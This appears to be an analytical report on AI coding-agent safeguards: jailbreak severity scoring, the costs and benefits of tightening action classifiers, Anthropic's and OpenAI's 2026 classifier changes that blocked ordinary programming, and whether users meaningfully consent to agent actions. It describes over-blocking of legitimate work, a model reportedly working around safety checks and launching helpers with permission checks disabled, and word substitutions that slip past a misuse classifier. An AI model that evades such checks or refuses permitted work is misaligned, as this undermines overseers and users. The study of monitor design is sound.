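A developer using an action classifier would be looking for sessions under attack, and the users in those sessions would usually be innocent. In principle, Anthropic could apply stricter checks only to sessions where Claude Code's probe for planted instructions finds something suspicious, but attacks the probe misses would not get those checks.

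### What makes a situation an emergency

In June, Anthropic proposed four criteria for scoring the severity of a jailbreak. It was drafting them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it released a fuller draft in July.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
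| Breadth of capability gain | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

Anthropic's example of the most severe class was a jailbreak that someone was already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banking systems. For this class, the company promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night.

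The July draft adds up the four scores to place a jailbreak on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain scores zero, the process ends at CJS-0. Otherwise, Anthropic can raise the level given by the total, for instance if the jailbreak has no near-term fix or becomes worse in combination with another, but can't lower it.

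A score can also go out of date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The draft assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

In September, Anthropic described a critical jailbreak as one that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and universal, on a model that gives attackers a great deal of help. Unlike the example from June, this description doesn't require an attack to have happened. That is an improvement, because an emergency measure should take effect before a power grid fails. The company had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm it hired, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests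 on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak.

If Anthropic's account of the June bypass is right, the bypass would probably score CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same things. It still led to the suspension of two models for all users and then to a stricter classifier. The framework came too late to influence that decision, but the case shows that a developer's severity score may have little to do with what triggers a global change.

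CNAS proposes slightly different criteria: universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the resulting material is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain the technique). Depth, which has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's list, distinguishes a jailbreak that works in a single exchange from one that lasts through hours of agentic work, and it matters a lot for tools that take actions.

CNAS also wants US government agencies to do the assessing. Under Anthropic's draft, the floor stops the company from lowering a score afterwards, but this offers little protection if the company also chose the four scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the new scale but want published rubrics and, eventually, an independent body to do the grading. They argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity because developers like to boast that their models have withstood testing.

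Governments have a longer record of grading emergencies. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews) describes a six-level US scale for cyber incidents, whose highest level means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. That scale grades incidents by their consequences, whereas Anthropic's grades techniques that may not have hurt anyone yet. A developer deciding whether to tighten a classifier needs both kinds of information.

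None of the published criteria includes the fix's downsides for other users. The criteria are for misuse classifiers, so they give little guidance on when to tighten something like auto mode.

### When tightening pays

The published error rates for auto mode can be used to roughly estimate the effects of such a decision. Suppose that during an attack Anthropic turned off the classifier's second stage, which clears most of the false alarms, and let the strict first stage decide alone. There is no known case of Anthropic doing this. Based on the March figures, the change would add 810 false blocks per 10,000 harmless actions and prevent about 10 misses per 100 dangerous ones.

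Let p be the share of reviewed actions that are dangerous, H the average cost of a miss and c the cost of a false block. Tightening pays if

0.104pH > 0.081(1 − p)c

The left side is the harm prevented per reviewed action, and the right side is the cost of the extra false blocks. The result depends heavily on p:

| Per million reviewed actions | Ordinary day (p = 1 in 10,000) | Attack (p = 1 in 100) |
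|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 100 | 10,000 |
| Extra dangerous actions blocked | About 10 | About 1,040 |
| Extra harmless actions blocked | About 81,000 | About 80,000 |
| Tightening pays if H exceeds | About 7,800c | About 77c |

If a false block delays the user by a minute, tightening on an ordinary day makes sense only if the average miss destroys more than about 130 hours of work. During the attack, the threshold is 77 minutes, and many deleted files would take longer than that to recreate. The classifier is equally weak in both cases, so discovering a weakness doesn't by itself justify tightening for everyone. The developer also needs evidence that dangerous actions have become much more common or much more harmful.

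The calculation also supports narrow measures. Suppose an attack reaches 1% of sessions, 1 in 100 actions in those sessions is dangerous, and the other sessions face no danger. Across all users, p is then 1 in 10,000. Tightening safeguards for everyone is justified only if H exceeds 7,800c, while tightening them for the affected sessions alone is justified if H exceeds 77c.

These results rest on several assumptions:

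- Both values of p are guesses. The nearest published figure comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, which caught the model working around safety checks or starting helpers with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That covers only a few kinds of dangerous behaviour.
- The error rates may not hold during an attack, and the gain of about 10 misses per 100 rests on a difference of only five or six actions out of 52. On the larger set of synthetic data thefts, the strict stage prevented only about 4 misses per 100, which raises the thresholds to about 20,800c and 206c.
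- Every false block costs the same. In practice the cost rises as blocks accumulate, because the session eventually goes back to manual prompts.
- Users carry on as before. Some would probably respond to the extra blocks by turning off all checks. If those sessions stop nothing and attempt as many dangerous actions as the rest, it would take only about one user in nine to let more dangerous actions through than before the tightening.

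The last assumption is the weakest, given how many users already bypass the checks. That weakness is another reason to let users opt out of an emergency tightening, so that those who can't tolerate it return to the ordinary classifier instead of having none.

### Better checks instead of stricter ones

A developer can sometimes reduce misses by giving the classifier better information rather than telling it to block more. The best evidence comes from Apollo Research's tests of auto mode. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The three datasets covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats.

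Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

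The held-out result is more convincing because Anthropic could have tailored its changes to the attacks it had seen. It is good evidence that a developer can improve protection for many users through one update. But Anthropic published no false positive rates from before and after the change, so the result doesn't show whether the update also blocked more harmless actions. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) notes that a monitor will block too much if it steps in as soon as a risky change appears, but will have fewer chances to stop the change if it waits until the agent executes or publishes it.

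Apollo Research expects to run such tests periodically, because developers update their monitors separately from their models. It sells a monitoring product, so it has a commercial interest in more of this work. Even a two-week test is too slow for an emergency. The extra context has to come from the user's machine, so a fix of this kind probably requires changing both the installed program and the server. In the first hours of an attack, the developer may have only the cruder options of a stricter threshold or a killswitch.

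## What stricter classifiers cost: Fable 5 and Codex in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened classifiers on their coding products within eight days of each other, and both changes reportedly blocked ordinary programming. Anthropic was closing a known gap in Fable 5's safeguards and warned users to expect more false positives. OpenAI made a routine change to the reviewer in Codex and undid it four days later. Neither company published how many more harmless requests or actions its change had blocked, so most of the evidence about the effect on legitimate work comes from benchmark scores, bloggers and later announcements.

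### Harmless requests blocked on purpose

Fable 5's safeguards were strict before anyone had reported a way past them. At the launch on 9 June, Anthropic acknowledged that they were "stricter than would be ideal" and would frustrate some users.

Much of this strictness came from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Requests range from harmless, such as ordinary debugging, to dangerous, such as chaining several software exploits into an attack. In between are requests that could come from a defender or an attacker, such as finding the vulnerabilities in a program. Anthropic wants to block the dangerous and the ambiguous requests, but classifiers often misclassify them. The company therefore moves the cut-off towards the harmless end, which also blocks a band of requests that it believes are probably fine.

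The margin catches some dangerous requests that look milder than they are, and it limits what a jailbreak can achieve. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to something inside the margin, or slightly past it, which is unlikely to help an attacker much. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, far fewer than a universal jailbreak does. With a wider margin, more jailbreaks are minor.

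Anthropic set a much wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and a wider one still for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The company argues that it would otherwise have had to keep Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. This is a reasonable defence of the launch, since a biologist whose question went to a weaker model was no worse off than if Fable 5 had not been released, but it is less comforting to someone who had bought a subscription to use Fable 5.

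Blocks inside the margin are false positives because the requests are harmless, but the classifier is working as intended. A better classifier can eliminate real mistakes without reducing safety, whereas narrowing the margin gives up some protection.

### The new cyber classifier

After the Amazon researchers' report and the government order that took Fable 5 offline, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the behaviour the report described. Fable 5 came back online with the new classifier on 1 July. Anthropic found that the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker.

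The 99% figure is for one technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations on it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, it agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that verdict covers the old safeguards too, it somewhat weakens the case for replacing them.

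Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users would see a notice each time, and Opus 4.8 would answer instead. The company did not publish how many more requests this would affect.

### Whether Fable 5 needed it

The change is hard to justify as protection against hackers, because weaker models could do the same work. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, could write the exploit. Opus 4.8 could do everything in Amazon's report, and requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8 instead. Someone who tried Amazon's technique after 1 July would therefore still have reached a capable model, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards blocked the request. The change added too little protection to justify even a modest number of false positives.

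This conclusion is open to doubt because Anthropic compared the models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and a weaker model can match a stronger one on easy examples. On a harder target, the same technique might have got something out of Fable 5 that Haiku 4.5 could never produce. The tests Anthropic describes don't rule this out, although it says the technique exposed none of Fable 5's unique abilities. A developer also has to maintain its safety margin, because attackers can build on a minor jailbreak it leaves unfixed.

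The alternative to more false positives may have been no access to Fable 5 at all. Anthropic worked on the new classifier with the government, which lifted its order on 30 June. If the classifier contributed to that decision, the benefit to users was large, even if the benefit to security was tiny.

Anthropic's later behaviour fits this explanation. By early September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* had announced that users could now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The underlying model had also become better at hacking, so Anthropic was allowing more help from a more capable system. The company may have learned to distinguish more reliably between finding flaws and exploiting them. But it seems at least as likely that it had never considered finding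 ordinary flaws very dangerous.

### What outsiders measured

Fable 5 had been available for only three days before its suspension, so few people had earlier results to compare with. BridgeMind, which runs the coding benchmark BridgeBench, was an exception. It reran its tests the day after the model came back, according to rentierdigital's blog post from that July, *I Paid Premium Price for the Best AI Model on the Market*.

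| BridgeBench category | June | July | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 86.2 | 25.9 | 70% |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 73.6 | 38.4 | 48% |
| Resistance to hallucination | 75.9 | 61.7 | 19% |

The low debugging score mostly reflects how often the classifier intercepted a task, not a collapse in Fable 5's ability. Only 3 of the 12 debugging tasks reached Fable 5, and the other 9 went to Opus 4.8. BridgeMind gave those 9 a zero regardless of what Opus 4.8 wrote, because Fable 5 was the model being tested and had not answered.

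The reported score of 25.9 is slightly too high to be a simple average, which can't exceed 25 with nine zeros out of twelve, so BridgeBench must weight its tasks or count something else as well. The score is about what one would expect from a model that did very well on the three tasks it was allowed to attempt, and it is not evidence that Fable 5 had become worse at debugging.

If BridgeMind scored the other categories in the same way and Fable 5's ability hadn't changed, the percentage fall in a category's score is roughly the share of work the classifier intercepted. For debugging, the estimate is 70%, close to the actual 75%. By the same estimate, the classifier intercepted about half of the refactoring work and a fifth of the hallucination tests.

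A zero is the right score for a buyer who wants to know how often Fable 5 will do the work. For a programmer who just wants a bug fixed, it is much too harsh, because Opus 4.8 may have fixed it. Suppose Opus 4.8 would score 70 on these tasks, which is only a guess. A user who got Fable 5 a quarter of the time and Opus 4.8 otherwise would see an average of

0.25 × 86.2 + 0.75 × 70 ≈ 74

That is a noticeable loss from 86.2, but nothing like a fall to 25.9.

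Fable 5's ratings changed little on Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Rentierdigital reports that its coding rating fell by 18 points, while its ratings for documents and expert text rose by 34 and 25. Arena uses the Elo scale from chess, on which an 18-point deficit means winning about 47 of every 100 votes against the earlier version. Most voters may have asked for things that never triggered the classifier, or they may have thought Opus 4.8's answers were nearly as good, but the post doesn't establish which.

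The blogger also logged four days of requests, and another model answered 29 of the 42, or 69%. The work included a security audit, login code and a failing server function. Every session on the audit or login code triggered the classifier, while writing and planning sessions never did. The 69% comes from one person doing security-heavy work, so most programmers probably had a much smaller share of their requests answered by another model. The blogger thinks the classifier reacts to words such as "exploit" and "auth", but this is a guess, because outsiders can't inspect it.

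Anthropic's own results give a cleaner estimate, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The Fable score includes tasks that its cyber safeguards passed to Opus 4.8. The stricter safeguards therefore lowered the score by about five percentage points, though some of the gap could be chance. Anthropic had already loosened the classifier by then, so the July version would probably have lowered the score more.

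Anthropic's results have the same scoring problem as BridgeMind's. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and Fable 5 scored 17.1%. But when a safeguard intervened, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a zero and let an Opus model finish the task for Fable 5.1. Some of the apparent progress may come from this difference.

### What one wrong block costs

A benchmark counts one task at a time, so it can miss the effect of a wrong block on the rest of a conversation. After a switch to Opus, the conversation stays there until the user changes it back. Changing back may not help, because the classifier checks the whole conversation, including the request that triggered it. Anthropic suggests editing that request before trying again.

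Companies that build their own software on Fable 5 use Anthropic's API, where automatic switching is off unless the customer sets it up. Without it, a blocked request returns a stop reason and the code 200, which normally means success. A program that checks only for error codes could treat the blocked request as finished work.

Users may also pay for blocked requests. Anthropic doesn't currently charge for a request that its cyber classifier blocks before the model has written anything. If the block comes later, the customer pays for what the model had read and written by then. Anthropic charges Opus prices for answers from Opus, so rentierdigital's complaint about paying Fable prices for Opus's work doesn't apply under the current rules.

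Anthropic is less generous with requests about biology or building advanced AI. It charges for those its classifiers block, even if the model has written nothing, and charges separately for an answer from Opus, a weaker model. The company says the charge for blocked requests disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that false positives are rarest in the categories where it applies. A student with a harmless question about viruses could still pay for both the refusal and the Opus answer.

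### Loosening the classifiers

Anthropic loosened the biology classifier first. Over several weeks it rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules for what to block and allow, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version would still generally catch dangerous research and dual-use research, which has both peaceful and harmful applications.

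The new classifier, which cut biology blocks by 85%, took effect in Anthropic's own products on 6 August, 58 days after Fable 5 launched. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms were to follow. Because of the suspension, people had been able to use Fable 5 on only about 39 of those days.

In August, Anthropic said that total biology-related fallbacks across its products had fallen by 85%. When it announced Fable 5.1, it used the same figure for a narrower claim, that blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine had fallen by that much. Either way, patients trying to understand a lab result gained a lot, while professional biologists gained much less because their research questions still went to Opus 5.

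The cyber classifier followed with Fable 5.1, about nine weeks after the July tightening. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. In the same announcement, it also credited the new safeguards with 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure. Part of the improvement came from allowing people to look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic had blocked this work on purpose, so that part reflects a change of policy and doesn't show that the classifier became more accurate.

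It isn't clear whether this undid the July tightening. If the July classifier multiplied the number of interventions by k, a 60% cut would have left 0.4k times as many as at launch, so users would have faced fewer than in June only if k was below 2.5. Anthropic hasn't published k, and BridgeMind's debugging tasks are too few to estimate it.

Some of the margin remains. Anthropic made Fable 5.2 the default Fable model in Claude Code on 9 November, and it still tells users on its help pages to expect "high fallback rates" on routine cybersecurity tasks. When it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic also kept sending its Opus models the requests to scan compiled programs for flaws.

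### The Codex review prompt

OpenAI's mistake involved Auto-review, also called Guardian, which is the action classifier in Codex. Auto-review follows a written prompt, and Codex v0.144.0 introduced a new version of that prompt on 9 July. Vaughan writes in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* that OpenAI wanted the classifier to catch more dangerous actions, but that it began to treat ordinary pushes to private repositories as data theft. Programmers push many times a day to send finished work to a project's shared server.

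OpenAI restored the old policy, request format and tool behaviour in v0.144.2 on 13 July. Its release note, which Vaughan quotes, gives the reason as "a prompting regression", meaning that the prompt change had made the reviewer worse. *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026), a page on the release-tracking site Tech Dev Notes, confirms that v0.144.0 left testing on 9 July.

The evidence about what the reviewer blocked is weaker. Vaughan cites the v0.144.0 release notes for the blocked pushes, which is odd because users found the fault only after the release. Vaughan gives no source for two other examples, publishing software packages and replacing old passwords and keys, and calls the false positive rate "catastrophic" without giving a figure. OpenAI shipped a worse prompt and withdrew it within four days, but the number of people affected is unknown.

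After a denial, OpenAI's Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by another route. The agent may continue with a safer alternative; otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. Its turn ends after three denials in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews.

These limits depend on denials being rare, and at OpenAI they normally were, at under 1% of reviewed actions. Ten denials in fifty is 20%, more than twenty times the usual rate. If the reviewer did block every push, an agent could finish its work, try three times to push it and then stop. Someone at the keyboard could push the work by hand in a few seconds, but after an unattended overnight run it would still be on the machine in the morning.

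The reviewer probably did not cause most of the complaints about Codex that summer. Vaughan's article lists at least ten reports of false positives between April and July, but confuses the reviewer with OpenAI's separate misuse classifier for cybersecurity. The misuse classifier can reroute a request from GPT-5.6 Sol to the weaker GPT-5.2, or hide the answer and flag the user's account. Several reports describe hidden answers or flagged accounts, and at least one dates from May, well before the new prompt.

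Restoring the old prompt did not help these users. In late August, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) described false positives from the misuse classifier as an ongoing problem, triggered by words such as "token" and "secrets". Verified security professionals can apply for looser checks, but Vaughan reports waits of several weeks, and one user complained that false positives had blocked the verification.

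Vaughan's earlier article recommends replacing suspicious words with milder ones, such as "credential leak" for "token exfiltration". If this works, the classifier is blocking programmers over their wording, and attackers could get past it by making the same substitutions.

### An emergency response and a faulty update

| | Fable 5's cyber classifier | Codex's review prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reported bypass, followed by a government order | A planned change meant to catch more dangerous actions |
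| Reach | Everyone using Fable 5, through Anthropic's servers | Auto-review users who installed the new version |
| Notice | An announcement the day before, and a message at each switch | No mention in Tech Dev Notes' summary; a release note on the reversal |
| Time to correction | About nine weeks, and only in part | Four days |
| Who bore the cost | Mostly people doing security-related programming | People whose agents needed to act outside the sandbox |

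The Fable 5 classifier was an emergency response to the loss of the model, not to a known wave of attacks. The Codex prompt was a routine update that went wrong, and the urgent step was reversing it, which made the reviewer less strict.

OpenAI could correct its mistake quickly because it had a working prompt to go back to. Anthropic could not restore the June classifier without reopening the gap that Amazon had found, so it had to train a more precise one or decide that some of the blocked work was acceptable, and it eventually did both. Other classifiers tightened in an emergency will probably be slow to loosen for the same reason, even if the developer agrees that they block too much.

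The two changes also reached users differently. According to the notes to a code change called *Use workspace requirements for guardian prompt override*, OpenAI ships the reviewer's default prompt inside the Codex program, and an organisation's administrator can replace it. Users who had not yet updated to v0.144.0 would have kept the old prompt, and organisations that had written their own would have kept theirs. Fable 5's users had no older classifier to keep. But OpenAI's repair reached only people who installed v0.144.2, while Anthropic could loosen its classifier without users installing anything.

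Anthropic gave much better warning than OpenAI, telling users the day before that they would see more false positives and in which kind of work. Tech Dev Notes' summary of v0.144.0 doesn't mention a new review prompt. *Codex CLI v0.144.0 Release Guide* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a new approval mode, easier logins for connected tools and usage credits as the headline changes. Readers who followed the guide's suggestion to combine the new approval mode with Auto-review would have sent more actions to the faulty reviewer.

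OpenAI's next tightening was narrower and more visible. On 5 August it released v0.146.1. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the only change was safer review defaults for models with strong hacking skills. These models now start in the sandbox and need approval to leave it, and Codex shows a notice when Auto-review is checking such a session. People using other models keep the settings they had chosen.

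## Consent to a single action

When Codex asks a user to let a command run outside the sandbox, it is asking for consent to a single action. Action-level consent is the user's agreement to a specific command, with specific effects, at a specific time. A user can also give it without being prompted, by ordering the action. Permission to delete yesterday's log file doesn't cover today's, and a user who approves a command without knowing what it will do has given very little consent.

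The effects are the hardest part to know. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that deletes old build files and then rebuilds the program. In one project, it deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in another with a different build file, it deletes the source code and its history. Neither a person nor a classifier can tell from the command alone which will happen.

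Most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effects on the files.

Replacing these prompts with a classifier can remove no more consent than the prompts were producing, and Anthropic's evidence suggests they were producing little.

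### What the testers missed

Anthropic hired 1,053 people through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Only the text of the prompt was false, so approving it did no damage.

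The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode stopped 89%. The testers also got worse as the session went on, but auto mode did not. Tiredness explains only part of the testers' failure, since even fresh testers missed about five in six of these commands.

The testers also stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode's classifier let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

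This was an easy test for the classifier, though. Presumably none of the testers had asked for the dangerous command, so the classifier only had to recognise the danger. In real sessions it often has to work out whether the user wanted a dangerous action, and its miss rate is much higher there: 17% on Anthropic's own cases and 54% on Yang and colleagues' ambiguous tasks. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused during the study.

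The tester study is also Anthropic's own, so it needs independent confirmation. Willison (2026) asks for "more independent confirmation" of another result from the same announcement, that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode.

Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. This gap supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. People may think about plans but approve commands without much thought. However, users also reject plans in order to edit them, by choosing "No, keep planning" and then telling Claude what to change. Many of the 39% are probably requests for a better plan, so the figure is weak evidence of how well users spot danger. It does show that users will disagree with the agent when they understand what it is proposing.

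### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, some manually approved and others run in auto mode. Its safety pipeline had flagged all of these sessions, and they came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

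These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged each kind. If its pipeline flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have had more harmful sessions overall. This is possible because auto mode sessions tend to run longer and have more chances to be flagged. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have had different habits or work. Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may also have run under a broad permission rule, without showing anyone a prompt.

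The comparison is still useful because it comes from real work in which losses occurred. It is fairly good evidence that manual approval lets serious accidents through, but weak evidence that auto mode is safer.

### Why other people did better

Two independent studies found people much more careful than Anthropic's testers.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions. Half of the actions would have broken a restriction the user had set. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a harmless-looking file built from the raw invoices. One group saw a short description of the next action. Another saw the original restriction, the exact action and a statement of the combined effect of the agent's steps.

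Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 Americans who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Group | What people saw | Unwanted requests | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 1,053 testers | A permission prompt for a command | 1 per session | 13.6% |
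| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt (20 people) | A short description of the action | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence prompt (20 people) | The restriction, the action and its combined effect | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action (34 people) | A plain-language description | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The biggest difference is probably how often something was wrong with a request. People who have to refuse half of what they see soon learn to check carefully, while a programmer who has approved forty harmless commands has learned not to. The volunteers also knew that their job was to judge requests, and they typically spent 16 seconds or more on each. The wording in Yan's study helped too, because "Read private messages" takes no technical knowledge to understand, while a long shell command can confuse even an experienced programmer.

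The conditions in Anthropic's study are closer to ordinary programming, where dangerous commands are rare and prompts interrupt other work. Its 13.6% figure is therefore the better guide to how people handle today's prompts, but the other two studies show that people can give meaningful consent.

Yan's results also show that an assistant can go beyond the task with the user's consent. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, 30 of 34 people said yes, although nobody had asked for the call. Excluding that action raises the group's success rate to 68%. Someone who reads "Add $12 travel insurance" and agrees has decided to buy insurance. In another group, a model screened the actions first and sent all seven unrequested ones to users to decide on, and they approved 46% of them.

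### How auto mode interprets the user's words

In auto mode, users usually don't click to approve an action, so the classifier has to rely on what they wrote to determine consent. A general request authorises little. For example, Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat "Can we fix this?" as a question, not an order.

Anthropic distinguishes "soft" blocks, which a specific instruction can lift, from hard ones. The only built-in hard rule prohibits data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets where they don't belong.

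Withholding consent is much easier than giving it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that "don't push" is enough to block pushes that the default rules allow, and the block lasts until the user lifts it. Permission to force-push, by contrast, has to name the branch. This bias is sensible when a mistake is permanent. However, when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, it can drop the message that set the limit, and the limit then stops applying.

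Users can't lift a hard block through anything they write in the conversation, but they can replace the built-in hard rules with their own in their settings. Claude Code also applies a user's narrow permission rules before the classifier checks the action, so a command approved that way is never checked against the hard rules.

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misreading whether the user had agreed. One remedy is to stop looking for agreement, and Anthropic tried a version of the classifier that saw only the agent's commands, not the user's messages. This version had the lowest miss rate of all, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, and Anthropic rejected it.

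A classifier can also block an action the user has consented to because the setting is dangerous. Ji and colleagues tested the April version of the classifier on tasks in low-risk and high-risk settings. It blocked 35% of the actions the user had authorised in high-risk settings, compared with 9% in low-risk ones, and still missed three-quarters of the unauthorised actions in high-risk settings. The higher risk seems to have made it block more actions without making it much better at telling whose jobs or services the agent was allowed to touch.

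OpenAI's reviewer rates authorisation and risk separately, and it can approve an unauthorised action if the risk is low enough. When Yang and colleagues spelled out the limits of each task, the reviewer gave 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, nearly always because the action was small or reversible. That may be a reasonable basis for approving changes to a temporary file, but it isn't consent, and a user who had just written "only my own files" would be right to object.

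### A force-push on the wrong day

Suppose a programmer has tidied up the history of a branch called fix-login, which nobody else uses, and types "force-push fix-login". A force-push overwrites the branch's history on the shared server, so the classifier has a soft rule against it. The message names both the action and the branch, so the command normally runs.

Suppose Anthropic has changed the rule from a soft block to a hard block for everyone that morning. There is no record of it doing this with force-pushes, but it has changed built-in rules before. Data exfiltration became a hard block earlier in 2026, and Anthropic says that until version 2.1.211 the classifier allowed pushes only to certain branches.

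The same message now gets a refusal, and rewording it doesn't help. In a few seconds, the programmer can either leave auto mode and approve the push at a prompt, or type the command in another window. Leaving auto mode also restores any broad permission rules, so if the programmer forgets to turn it back on, the rest of the session may run with fewer checks than before the tightening. If the push was the last step of an overnight job, nobody is there to approve it or type the command.

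A colleague with a narrow rule allowing that exact command, perhaps written months ago and forgotten, would notice nothing. Claude Code would apply the old permission but refuse the order the programmer had just given.

The delay is small, but the programmer's consent is about as strong as consent to a single action can be. The programmer chose the command, named the target, understands the effect and is the only person affected. Whether overriding that consent is justified depends on what went wrong that morning.

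If Anthropic had found that the classifier was accepting vague requests as permission to force-push, a hard block would be excessive. Claude Code already has a type of rule that requires the user's confirmation even in auto mode, and users can write such rules. Applying one to every force-push would catch the vague cases and let the programmer confirm with a keystroke. In an unattended run, the rule would have much the same effect as a hard block because nobody would be there to confirm.

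If attackers had found a way to make planted text look like the user's own message, no instruction in the conversation would be reliable evidence of what the user wanted. An approval prompt would still be genuine because it appears outside the conversation, but the tester study suggests that most people would approve the attacker's push without noticing. Making the user type the branch's name would make the prompt harder to approve by reflex and would take the programmer perhaps three seconds. A hard block would be defensible until such a prompt existed.

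The case for a hard block is strongest when the tool is at fault, for example when a bug sends a force-push to the wrong branch. The programmer agreed to overwrite only the fix-login branch, so blocking the command doesn't override their consent.

### Whether a careless click counts

Consent normally requires some understanding of what one is agreeing to. By that standard, many approvals in Claude Code aren't consent, and a classifier that replaces them removes only a formality. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions makes a similar assumption. In manual sessions, the user had usually approved the harmful action, either at a prompt or through an earlier rule, but Anthropic graded the sessions on whether the user had requested it.

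This is a good argument about prompts that nobody reads, but it doesn't extend to the force-push. The tester study measured only how people respond when an agent interrupts them with its own idea, not what happens when the user has the idea and tells the agent to carry it out. When a user clicks "yes" without looking, the click means little, but that is no reason to ignore an order the same user typed out in full.

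Careless clicks can also turn into standing permissions. By June 2026, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely participants checked an agent depended on factors such as time pressure and the importance of the task. The study concludes that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since those approvals may only reflect fatigue.

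The usual reply is that poor consent should be improved, not removed, and there is decent evidence that better prompts help. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved 55% of the unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and 24.2% with a prompt that spelled out the consequences. Most of the gain came from giving people more information. With a plain chronological log of the same facts, the approval rate was 32.5%, and the difference between the log and the better prompt could be chance. The better prompt also made people slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

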